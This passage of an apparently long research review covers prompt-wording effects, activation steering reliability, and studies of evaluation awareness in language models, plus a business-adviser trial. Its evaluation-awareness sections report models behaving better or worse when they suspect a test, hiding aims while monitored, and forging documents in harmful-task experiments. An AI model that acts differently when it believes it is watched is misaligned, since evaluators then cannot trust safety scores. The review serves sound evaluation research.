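|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | +8.6 points | +12.1 points |
| 90 of 100 | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| 51 of 100 | +1.5 points | −1.5 points |

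Meincke and colleagues conclude that format instructions help consistently, but the result in the bottom row is indistinguishable from no effect. The instruction may have made the models more consistent without making them right on more questions. It may also have made their answers easier for a grading program to read. A developer who needs the right answer every time has a reason to keep the instruction, while one who takes the majority answer from many attempts does not.

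### Politeness in three languages

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared friendly, deferential, blunt, condescending and plainly direct prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, with 100 prompts per style in each language. In a friendly prompt, for example, the user politely asks for help understanding quantum entanglement, while in a blunt one the user expresses disbelief that the model doesn't already know about it. Five models each answered every prompt three times: with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after an impolite one. This produced 22,500 responses.

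Mehta and colleagues scored each response automatically, by averaging eight measures such as coherence, readability and the absence of toxic language. The score is at most 1 and doesn't include whether the answer is correct. Subtracting the average score for blunt prompts from the average for friendly ones gives the effect of friendliness:

| Model | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | −0.035 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
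| GPT-4o mini | −0.013 | +0.030 | −0.107 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.053 | −0.030 | −0.038 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +0.045 | +0.045 | −0.060 |
| Llama 3 | −0.067 | −0.073 | −0.093 |

The sign of the effect differs between languages for three of the five models, and between models in English and Hindi. The models all agree only in Spanish, where blunt prompts scored higher than every other style. Mehta and colleagues recommend deferential prompts for Hindi, but these scored highest for only two models, Claude and Llama. They also report that politeness improves responses by up to 11%. That figure compares Llama's English scores after polite and impolite conversations (0.639 and 0.578). It doesn't reflect the style of the prompt itself, since Llama's best English scores came from blunt prompts.

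These differences are hard to interpret because one of the eight measures checks how well the response matches the prompt, so rewording the prompt can change the score even if the response stays the same. The readability formula uses constants fitted to English. Mehta and colleagues also give no margins of error for these averages. The large Spanish differences deserve a follow-up with a better measure, but a difference of 0.03 could easily come from the scoring.

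### Single adjectives

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) tested even smaller changes by adding sets of adjectives, drawn from a random list of 100, to the instructions for multiple-choice questions. The 285 questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each of five models answered every question 200 times, with a different set of adjectives in the instructions each time.

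Malmqvist estimated the influence of each adjective by its *Shapley value*, the average change in accuracy from adding it, taken over every order in which the adjectives could be added. Like other averages, a Shapley value can hide a reversal. Suppose a model scores 60% with no adjectives, 64% with "academic", 62% with "plain" and 62% with both. Adding "plain" raises accuracy by 2 points on its own but lowers it by 2 points when "academic" is already there, so its Shapley value is zero.

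In the main results, "academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o mini. Malmqvist suggests that OpenAI's fine-tuning gave the two models opposite preferences. To see whether the position of an adjective matters, Malmqvist then repeated the analysis for each model's most influential adjectives. The instruction came before the question, after it, or as a request to act like an expert with the quality in question. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

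| Model and adjective | Before the question | After the question | As an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, "academic" | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, "active" | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| o3, "active" | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, "advanced" | −0.5 | −3.9 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, "sarcastic" | −7.2 | −25.5 | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, "zany" | −25.3 | −23.0 | −11.8 |

The word "academic" hurts performance by only 0.6 points, and it helps when moved to the end of the prompt. The paper's main text describes "active" as harmful to o3 and helpful to GPT-4o mini, but the table contradicts this, so that reversal is poorly established. By contrast, "zany" and "sarcastic" substantially hurt performance in all three positions.

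Noise may account for many of the smaller effects, since Malmqvist estimated 100 values per question from only 200 right-or-wrong results. For Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the ten most influential adjectives had 13% of the total influence, barely more than the 10% they would have if all adjectives were equally influential. Their ranking was also almost uncorrelated with the ranking on a second benchmark (0.002). Malmqvist takes this to mean that different words matter for different tasks, but unreliable estimates could also produce a correlation near zero. The top adjectives all passed a statistical significance test, but Malmqvist had selected them for their large effects in the same data.

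### A safety instruction in English and Japanese

Fukui (2026) reports a reversal called "alignment backfire" in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. In each simulation, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, held a 15-turn conversation as residents of a facility where an authority figure imposes increasing sexual coercion and punishes those who resist. Fukui instructed 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep to ethical reasoning under pressure. Fukui ran 15 simulations for each number of instructed agents in each of two languages, or 150 in all.

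The outcome was a *collective pathology index*:

$$\text{CPI} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual content}) - z(\text{protective speech})$$

Each term starts from the share of the agents' statements that contain the feature in question, and z expresses that share as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A program counted text in parentheses or asterisks as private thoughts, and used lists of keywords to find sexual and protective content. These are the average values of the index:

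| Agents with the instruction | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −0.52 | −0.34 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| English | +1.27 | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −1.22 |
| Average of the two | +0.37 | −0.01 | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The index rises with every step in Japanese and falls with every step in English, while the average of the two is nearly flat above 0%. Only the changes within each language are meaningful, because Fukui appears to have standardised the two languages separately. (The paper describes standardising within each combination of language and share of agents, but every average would then be zero.)

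The evidence that the instruction works differently in the two languages is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm in Japanese. From 0% to 100%, the index rises by 1.5 in Japanese, about 2.2 times its standard error, and falls by 2.5 in English, about 5.2 times its standard error. The difference between these two changes is 4.7 times its standard error. A crossover requires the Japanese effect to be positive, and that is the least certain of the three results. Moreover, Fukui found it in an exploratory study, after the four hypotheses from a pilot had failed. This study was not preregistered, although the abstract describes all four studies in the paper as preregistered.

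The Japanese result did not appear in two other models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. Their indices fell by amounts indistinguishable from zero in Japanese and fell further in English, significantly so for GPT-4o mini. The instruction also did not reliably increase protective speech in either model, so its effect on them is unclear.

Fukui then tested Llama in 16 languages, and the index rose in eight of them, including Dutch, Italian and French. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether the index had risen or fallen, so the changes in the two groups could not overlap. The full analysis added tests with 30%, 50% and 70% of agents instructed. In that analysis, the instruction clearly lowered the index in one language group and had no significant effect in the other. It therefore failed to help the second group as a whole, but there is little evidence that it did harm.

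How much the reversal matters also depends on whether the index measures anything bad. The split between the 16 languages came entirely from private thoughts. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, interprets these as withdrawal, but an agent might write one because it is reluctant to go along with the coercion. When all the agents in a Japanese group had the instruction, 69% of their private thoughts came at the turn that introduced sexual themes. The keyword count has a similar weakness, since a statement refusing a sexual act may have to mention it.

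In Japanese, the instruction had the opposite effect on another outcome, raising the refusal rate from 52% to 74% when the authority figure ordered the group to be silent. Fukui argues that these refusals were weak, because about 89% of protective statements in Japanese appealed to group harmony without confronting anyone, compared with 41% in English. However, the Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so it can explain a change in the index only together with something else, such as the increase in protective speech.

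The instruction was also in English in every simulation. Llama may handle an English instruction less well when the conversation is in another language, and Fukui acknowledges that this would be a simpler explanation than a difference in culture. A Japanese version of the instruction would test this. The study shows that one English prompt changed Llama's text for simulated groups differently in different languages. It doesn't show that safety training makes models more dangerous to Japanese users, because Fukui changed only a prompt and the simulations involved no people.

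### How activation steering works

A prompt changes what a model reads, whereas activation steering changes the numbers it computes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied a popular steering method called contrastive activation addition, which works as follows:

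1. Researchers collect multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the target behaviour, such as honesty, and the other does not. They randomise which of the two is option A.
2. They give the model each question twice, once with each option filled in as the answer, and record the activations at the answer in one chosen layer.
3. For each question, they subtract the activations for the non-matching answer from those for the matching answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences.
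4. When the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations in the same layer.

If $d_i$ is the difference for question i and there are n questions, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

and steering replaces the activations h with h + λv. The multiplier λ is the dose. A negative value should push the model away from the behaviour.

To measure the effect on a single input, researchers compare the model's logits, its scores for the two possible answers:

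$$m = \text{logit(matching answer)} - \text{logit(other answer)}$$

The effect of steering is the value of m with steering minus its value without. Tan and colleagues computed m for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call its slope *steerability*. An input is *anti-steerable* if the slope is negative, which means that adding the vector makes the target behaviour less likely.

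### Inputs that move in the wrong direction

Most earlier work had reported only average effects. Tan and colleagues tested 40 sets of questions about behaviours and personality traits on two small chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. On several sets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering shifted the model's answers in the opposite direction to the one intended. In some sets, the inputs formed two separate clusters, and steering had the intended effect on one and the opposite effect on the other.

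The clusters sometimes reflected the form of the question more than the behaviour. Steering worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was option B in a set about whether a model accepts correction, and when it was option A in a set about whether a model knows that it is a language model. Whether the answer was worded as "yes" or "no" also mattered. These biases appeared even though the questions used to compute the vectors were balanced between the options. They explained much of the variation between inputs on some sets but left most of it unexplained on others.

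In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at λ = 1. About a third of all inputs moved in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. They also computed vectors from seven variations of the prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. All seven versions had a positive effect on average, but each still moved some inputs in the wrong direction.

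An input can be anti-steerable without being a negative flip. If steering lowers m from 5 to 4.8, the input counts as anti-steerable although the model still strongly prefers the same answer. The anti-steerable share therefore overstates how often steering changes an answer for the worse. The share can also be the same for a vector that shifts inputs slightly in both directions and one that strongly helps half of them and strongly hurts the rest. An evaluator needs the size of each effect as well as its sign.

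Steering also has to work with prompts other than those used to compute the vector. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the model behaved similarly under both prompts before steering. This is a practical problem because developers most need steering to make a model do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

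### Why agreement among the examples matters

A steering vector that averages activation differences can point away from some of them. Two dimensions are enough to show how, though real activations have thousands. Suppose a researcher computes the vector from ten questions, six of which have the difference (4, 1). The other four could have (4, −1), which is a similar direction, or (−4, 1), which is almost the opposite direction.

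| | Similar directions | Conflicting directions |
|---|---|---|
| Six questions | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Four questions | (4, −1) | (−4, 1) |
| Steering vector (average) | (4, 0.2) | (0.8, 1) |
| Length of the vector | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Cosine similarity with the six | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity with the four | 0.96 | −0.42 |

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. When the differences conflict, they partly cancel, which makes the steering vector shorter. The vector also points away from the differences for the four questions in the minority.

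To connect this with the model's answers, let $g_i$ be the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise m fastest for input i. For small doses,

$$\text{effect on input } i \approx \lambda \, (g_i \cdot v)$$

where the dot product $g_i \cdot v$ is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and negative if they are more. If each question in the example responds most strongly along its own difference, the dot products for the conflicting case are proportional to 4.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. Steering then helps six questions and hurts four. Its average effect is still positive, because 0.6 × 4.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.64. Increasing λ makes the gains and the losses larger together, and reversing its sign merely exchanges the questions that gain and those that lose.

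Braun and colleagues' results fit this picture. Steering had larger effects and fewer inputs were anti-steerable on question sets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. On the sets that were hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along the steering direction.

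The evidence is a correlation across question sets in one model, so it doesn't prove that disagreement causes the failures. The correlation is still useful because developers can measure agreement before steering, from the questions they used to compute the vector. They can run the same check on vectors meant to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

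Changing the prompts used to compute a steering vector is unlikely to help much. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions with different prompts. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but worked about equally well. How well steering worked depended mainly on the behaviour. Braun (2025) concludes in a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

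Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some apparently single behaviours as several different ones. In the two-dimensional example, separate vectors for the six questions and the four would steer all ten correctly, but the developer would need a way to tell which vector a new input requires. Some newer methods change the activations by an amount that depends on the input, instead of adding the same vector every time. Braun and colleagues did not test these methods and are unsure whether their findings apply to them.

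### Stronger steering

The approximation above is a straight line, so it predicts that doubling λ doubles the effect. This holds only for small doses, because the later layers of a model don't respond in proportion to changes in their input. Adding a term for curvature gives

$$\text{effect on input } i \approx a_i \lambda - b_i \lambda^2$$

where $a_i$ is the initial slope, $g_i \cdot v$, and $b_i$ describes how quickly the benefit fades. If both are positive, the curve has the same shape as the one for reward over-optimisation: the effect peaks and then becomes negative beyond twice the peak dose.

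These two invented inputs have the same initial slope, a = 1, but different curvature:

| λ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on input 1 (b = 0.2) | +0.45 | +0.80 | +1.05 |
| Effect on input 2 (b = 1) | +0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Weak steering helps on input 2, but strong steering hurts. Tan and colleagues' measure would not detect this because they fitted a line to doses that are symmetric around zero, and the curvature term doesn't affect the slope for such doses. Both inputs would therefore have a steerability of exactly 1. Braun and colleagues' measure uses only λ = 1, so it would show no effect on input 2 and would miss both the gain at 0.5 and the loss at 1.5. An evaluator looking for a turning point has to examine the effect at each dose separately.

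The curvature arises partly because strong steering outweighs the original activations. Models such as Llama rescale the activations before each further step, so only their direction matters. Suppose the original activations have length 10 and the steering vector has length 2 and is at right angles to them. The cosine similarity between the steered and original activations is then 0.98 at λ = 1, 0.71 at λ = 5 and 0.24 at λ = 20. At λ = 20, the activations at that point in the text are similar for every input, so the model has lost much of the information it needs to respond to the question.

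A multiple-choice score may not show this damage, because it only compares two possible answers. As Braun notes in the thesis, earlier researchers found that strong steering can make a model's written text worse. The target behaviour and the quality of the text can then change in opposite directions as the dose rises, as in this invented example:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
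| Coherent responses | 100% | 98% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Coherent responses that show the behaviour | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| All responses that are coherent and show the behaviour | 40% | 59% | 68% | 60% | 36% |

The second row counts only coherent responses and rises throughout, so an evaluator who discarded the incoherent ones would choose λ = 4. But the share of useful responses, in the bottom row, peaks at λ = 2 and is lower at λ = 4 than with no steering.

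## Does a model behave better or worse when it suspects a test?

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test, which is the most visible sign of evaluation awareness. Many researchers assume that this awareness makes a model look safer than it is, because the model refuses harmful requests that it would accept from an ordinary user. If so, evaluators should revise safety scores downwards.

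To see how large the revision would be, suppose that a model suspects a test in a share p of its test responses and never in ordinary use, and that suspicion changes its refusal rate by δ. Then

$$\text{measured refusal rate} = \text{refusal rate in ordinary use} + p\,\delta$$

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to each of 52 harmful requests, chosen because they often provoke suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in 37% of its responses. It refused in 63.3% of those and 36.3% of the rest, for an overall refusal rate of 46.3%. If suspicion caused the whole difference, δ would be 27 points and the measured refusal rate would be 10 points too high.

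But this comparison can't establish δ, or even its sign, because a blatantly harmful request may cause both suspicion and refusal. Establishing δ requires an experiment that changes the model's suspicion while keeping the request the same.

### Evidence that suspicion makes models look safer

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, edited the reasoning of models that OpenAI had trained not to scheme. They then counted covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Covert actions became more common when they removed awareness of the test from the reasoning and less common when they added it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, describe the increase after removal as reliable.

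Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that showed almost no misaligned behaviour in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes how Anthropic identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training and steered the model against them. Suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content greatly reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose.

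That result needs a control, because misbehaviour that starts near zero has little room to fall, and any disturbance to the model might raise it. Zhuang and Aranguri cite evidence for this concern from Read and colleagues, who found that unrelated steering vectors matched the effect of vectors designed to suppress awareness.

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) avoided this problem. They took responses in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, voiced suspicion of a test, and had the model continue from just before or just after the suspicious sentence. Everything up to that sentence was the same, so the harmfulness of the request can't explain a difference. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the sentence caused the change in compliance. The causal result covers one model and one set of harmful requests.

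Even if δ is positive, the bias also depends on how often a model suspects a test, which can change quickly. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open-weight model that are identical except that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Voiced awareness of being tested was roughly twice as common in that version. Across training, it rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning, then collapsed during training on preferences between responses, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

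*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports no such collapse when the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took an honesty test. The share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 3.4%, 3.8% and 6.1% after the three stages. An estimate of p therefore applies to one version of a model on one test.

### Models that comply more when they suspect a test

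Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that awareness of being tested can also make models look less safe (*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, later retitled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*). They studied three open-weight, 32-billion-parameter models: QwQ, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They found a direction in each model's activations that distinguished reasoning about being tested from other reasoning, then edited the model's weights along this direction to strengthen or weaken its awareness.

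The outcome was whether the model carried out 150 harmful tasks by calling a document-writing tool. Each task came in two versions. In one, for instance, the model had to forge a transcript from Stanford University, and in the other from "Test University". These are the shares of tasks that the models carried out:

| Model | Institution | Awareness weakened | Unmodified | Awareness strengthened |
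|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Fictional | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | Fictional | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Fictional | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

More awareness made QwQ and the distilled model carry out more harmful tasks, contrary to the usual assumption. Weakening Qwen3's awareness doubled its harmful behaviour, which fits the assumption, but strengthening it brought no improvement. The share of real-institution tasks Qwen3 carried out rose from 20.1% to 22.2%, a difference of about three tasks that may be chance. The direction of the effect on Qwen3 therefore depends on the comparison: with strengthened awareness, it carried out slightly more of these tasks than the unmodified model, but 20 points fewer than the model with weakened awareness.

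One reason for the increases may be that the edit also made the models more likely to treat a scenario as fictional. On a separate set of prompts, the share of QwQ's responses that treated the scenario as fictional rose from 32% to 71%. A model that suspects that its refusals are being tested has a reason to refuse, but one that thinks the whole situation is invented may see no harm in complying. Consistent with this, all three unmodified models forged documents more readily for fictional institutions. Part of that difference is sensible, because a fraudster has little use for a transcript from a university that doesn't exist.

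The Qwen3 result is harder to interpret. Abdelnabi and Salem limited edit strength to 0.35 when weakening awareness and 0.07 when strengthening it. They compared the edited models only with the unmodified one, and an equally strong edit in an unrelated direction might also have disrupted Qwen3's refusals.

Their data also show why correlations are a poor guide. Steering QwQ's awareness had no significant effect on its compliance with requests for harmful text, although the unmodified model was more cautious when it showed signs of awareness, complying in 16.4% of those cases and 38.8% of the others. Abdelnabi and Salem believe the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful, but they doubt whether their automated grader could recognise partial refusals.

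Newer models may also respond in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an unreviewed post that LessWrong's automatic filter rejected, reports what happened when models were told that safety researchers would review their responses. With this message, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmful requests 34 percentage points less often, and Qwen3-235B refused them 22 points more often. In two later samples with a broader mix of prompts, the effects went in the same directions but were only 5 to 7 points. The post attributes the smaller effects to the broader mix of prompts. Selection may also have contributed, because these two models stood out among eight in the first sample, and effects picked for their size tend to be smaller when measured again. Four other models in the later samples did not clearly respond to the message.

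### Testing abilities and testing limits

A model that suspects a test may have different ideas about what the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri sorted Qwen3-32B's suspicions by whether the model took the user to be testing its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, or its limits, such as whether it would refuse. The full set had 55 requests and about 27,000 responses. The last two columns below compare each group with two different references:

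| Suspicion voiced | Refusal rate | Against no suspicion | Against the average suspicious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | reference | −27.2 |
| Test of abilities | 42.6% | +7.9 | −19.3 |
| Test of limits | 79.8% | +45.1 | +17.9 |
| Both | 54.1% | +19.4 | −7.8 |
| Unspecified test | 77.2% | +42.5 | +15.3 |

Zhuang and Aranguri conclude that the two kinds of awareness have "opposite-signed" relationships with refusal. The signs are opposite only in the last column, which compares each kind with other suspicious responses. Compared with responses that voice no suspicion, both kinds go with more refusal. An evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves with ordinary users needs the comparison with responses that voice no suspicion.

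The distinction still matters for the size of the bias. Each kind of suspicion appears in about 11% of the responses, so a developer who eliminated either one could report the same reduction in awareness. But if the differences in the table were causal, eliminating suspicions about abilities would lower the overall refusal rate by about 0.8 points, while eliminating suspicions about limits would lower it by about 5 points.

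To test whether suspicion causes the differences, Zhuang and Aranguri took one response without suspicion for each of 52 requests and cut its reasoning at a random point. They then inserted a sentence expressing suspicion and had the model continue 50 times. They tried five sentences about tests of abilities, six about tests of limits and one that didn't specify what the test was for.

The paper's main text reports that sentences about limits increased compliance and that most of those about abilities reduced it. Its appendix lists nearly the same numbers as changes in refusal, which reverses the finding. The appendix must be right, because it gives the refusal rates themselves and the paper's discussion agrees with it:

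| Inserted suspicion | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 52 original responses) | | | 42.3% |
| Test of abilities (5 sentences) | 48.8% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| Unspecified test (1 sentence) | | | 58.7% |
| Test of limits (6 sentences) | 60.4% | 70.7% | 63.8% |

Refusal was higher with every sentence than in the original responses. The reported shifts go in opposite directions because Zhuang and Aranguri measured them against the unspecified suspicion rather than the original responses. Even against the unspecified suspicion, one of the ability sentences, about whether the model can produce the requested content, raised refusal by about 3 points.

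The 42.3% for the original responses is only a rough reference, however. With one response per request, its standard error is about 7 points, so it is not clearly lower than the 48.8% for the weakest sentence. The inserted sentences also interrupt the model with doubt, which might make it reconsider a harmful request even if the doubt had nothing to do with a test. Inserting an unrelated doubt at the same points would separate the effect of suspecting a test from the effect of doubt in general.

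The contrast between sentences about abilities and sentences about limits is better supported because both kinds interrupt the model in the same way. Zhuang and Aranguri emphasise a gap of 21.9 points, but this is the difference between the sentence that led to the least refusal and the one that led to the most, and the latter explicitly mentions refusal. The averages for the two kinds of sentence differ by about 9 points. Zhuang and Aranguri found the same general pattern in OLMo 3, including the exception.

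Steering can change which kind of test a model says it suspects. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness of being tested, the share of its suspicions that concerned a test of its abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share that concerned a test of its limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. Steering also raised compliance from 57.3% to 71.3% when the model suspected a test of its abilities, but hardly changed it when the model suspected a test of its limits. Across these two groups combined, compliance rose from about 38% to about 60%, and roughly half of that increase came from the change in the mix of suspicions. With stronger awareness, a model can therefore refuse less often when it voices suspicion, even if it generally refuses more when it voices suspicion than when it doesn't.

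### Misbehaviour for the tester's benefit

Baek and colleagues propose another reason why awareness might make behaviour worse. Models are often *sycophantic*, meaning that they conform to what people seem to want. A model that recognises a safety test might misbehave because AI researchers would find that interesting. Baek and colleagues call this "performative misalignment". It would make a model look more dangerous in tests than it is in ordinary use.

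Some models behave well when told that researchers are monitoring them and badly when told that they are not. The usual interpretation is that these models hide their true aims while somebody is watching. Baek and colleagues argue that concealment can't fully explain this behaviour if models that misbehave when told they are unmonitored still suspect a test. They told several models that they were in ordinary use and then asked whether this was an evaluation. The models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised that share by 13 to 27 points compared with everyday writing.

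The inference is weak because nobody checked whether the model misbehaved in the same cases in which it suspected a test. If a model answers "evaluation" 40% of the time, all of its misbehaviour could come from the 60% of cases in which it answers "ordinary use". Asking the question may also make the model suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might misbehave despite noticing signs of a test, if it considered those signs unreliable.

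Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic. This made three out of four models significantly better at telling test-like contexts from ordinary ones, but raised misalignment by less than 5 points. They count this in favour of their hypothesis, but it arguably counts against it, because a sycophantic model that misbehaves for testers should misbehave more as it gets better at recognising them. A more direct test would raise awareness in the monitored and unmonitored conditions separately and measure misbehaviour in each. They don't claim to have ruled out scheming, and their results are best read as support for an alternative explanation that existing tests can't exclude.

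### When voiced suspicion makes little difference

Other experiments suggest that δ may often be close to zero. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted suspicion of a test into the reasoning of eight open-weight models as they answered questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. As a control, they inserted reflective sentences unrelated to testing. Suspicion inserted about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on any of the four sets of questions. Suspicion inserted at the very start made political answers more non-committal by 11.3 percentage points. A model may therefore settle on an answer early and voice suspicion afterwards.

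Some large effects are hidden in the pooled results. On the political questions, gpt-oss-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that changed became non-committal, so the shifts partly cancelled. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B, which is the main model in Zhuang and Aranguri's study and one of the three in Abdelnabi and Salem's, so the findings of both studies may not be typical of other models. The models rarely gave harmful answers to begin with, so suspicion could not make them much safer.

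Zhuang and Aranguri's data show a near-zero difference in Qwen3-32B's refusal rates with and without a suspicious sentence. They repeated Aranguri and Bloom's design, restarting the model just before or just after the sentence. When restarted before it, the model voiced the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of continuations, usually almost at once. Zhuang and Aranguri considered the experiment uninterpretable and did not compare the overall refusal rates, but these can be calculated from the figures in their appendix. For suspicions about abilities, the model refused in 45.5% of continuations with the sentence and 45.7% without it. For suspicions about limits, the rates were 74.6% and 73.5%.

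Deleting the sentence had almost no effect because the request and the model's earlier reasoning were enough to make it suspicious again. This result therefore doesn't show that awareness has no effect. In Kimi K2.5, the sentence itself affected the model's behaviour. A monitor that deletes sentences expressing suspicion might therefore change one model's behaviour but not another's.

Awareness can also affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, an optional feature of Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the researchers deliberately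 trained this behaviour, the result shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

Heidari and colleagues found signs of unvoiced awareness in six ordinary open-weight models. The researchers could distinguish test prompts from everyday ones using the models' activations, although at least 93.9% of the responses voiced no awareness. How test-like a prompt appeared in the activations correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model voiced suspicion. The "no suspicion" group in a table like Zhuang and Aranguri's may therefore include responses in which the model had recognised the test. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes detecting awareness from the model's scores for possible next words instead of waiting for the model to voice suspicion.

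### Correcting a safety score

These results rule out a standard correction, such as always lowering a measured refusal rate by 10 points. In Abdelnabi and Salem's tasks with real institutions, weakening test awareness raised the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out from 20.1% to 41.8%, and lowered QwQ's from 36.2% to 28.8%. Qwen3 therefore looked safer than QwQ when both were unmodified, but less safe when both had weakened awareness. A standard correction would shift both scores by the same amount, so it could not reverse their order.

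An evaluator has to measure the direction for each model and each test. It is also a mistake to assume that the version with the least awareness best represents ordinary use. Models sometimes suspect a test when talking to real users, so the bias is

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{rate in ordinary use} = (p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{use}})\,\delta$$

if suspicion has the same effect in both settings. Suppose that δ is 27 points and that a model suspects a test in 37% of test responses. The bias is 10 points if it is never suspicious in ordinary use, but about 4.6 points if it is suspicious 20% of the time. Removing all awareness would then overcorrect by about 5 points. If the model were more suspicious of its users than of the test, the sign of the bias would reverse even though δ had not changed.

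## Whom does AI assistance help, and whom does it harm?

The outcomes so far have been a model's own answers and actions. This section covers *uplift*, the change in what people achieve when they have access to an AI system. Despite the name, uplift can be negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that some studies find that access makes people perform worse. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model, because the user decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.

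### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They picked 322 owners at random to use the adviser over WhatsApp, where it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got standard business training guides as a placebo, because such guides usually have almost no effect. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profit and combined the answers into one index.

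They had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below the median. These are the effects from the 2024 working paper, in standard deviations of the index:

| Businesses | Effect | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | 0.36 |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 0.07 |
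| Difference between the two halves | +0.27 | +0.06 to +0.48 | 0.013 |

(The paper prints the lower end of the last interval as −0.06, which would contradict the p-value.)

The adviser seems to have harmed the weaker half of the businesses and helped the stronger half, leaving an average effect indistinguishable from zero. In the later version, published in *Management Science*, Otis and colleagues put the weaker businesses' loss at nearly 10% and write that the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%".

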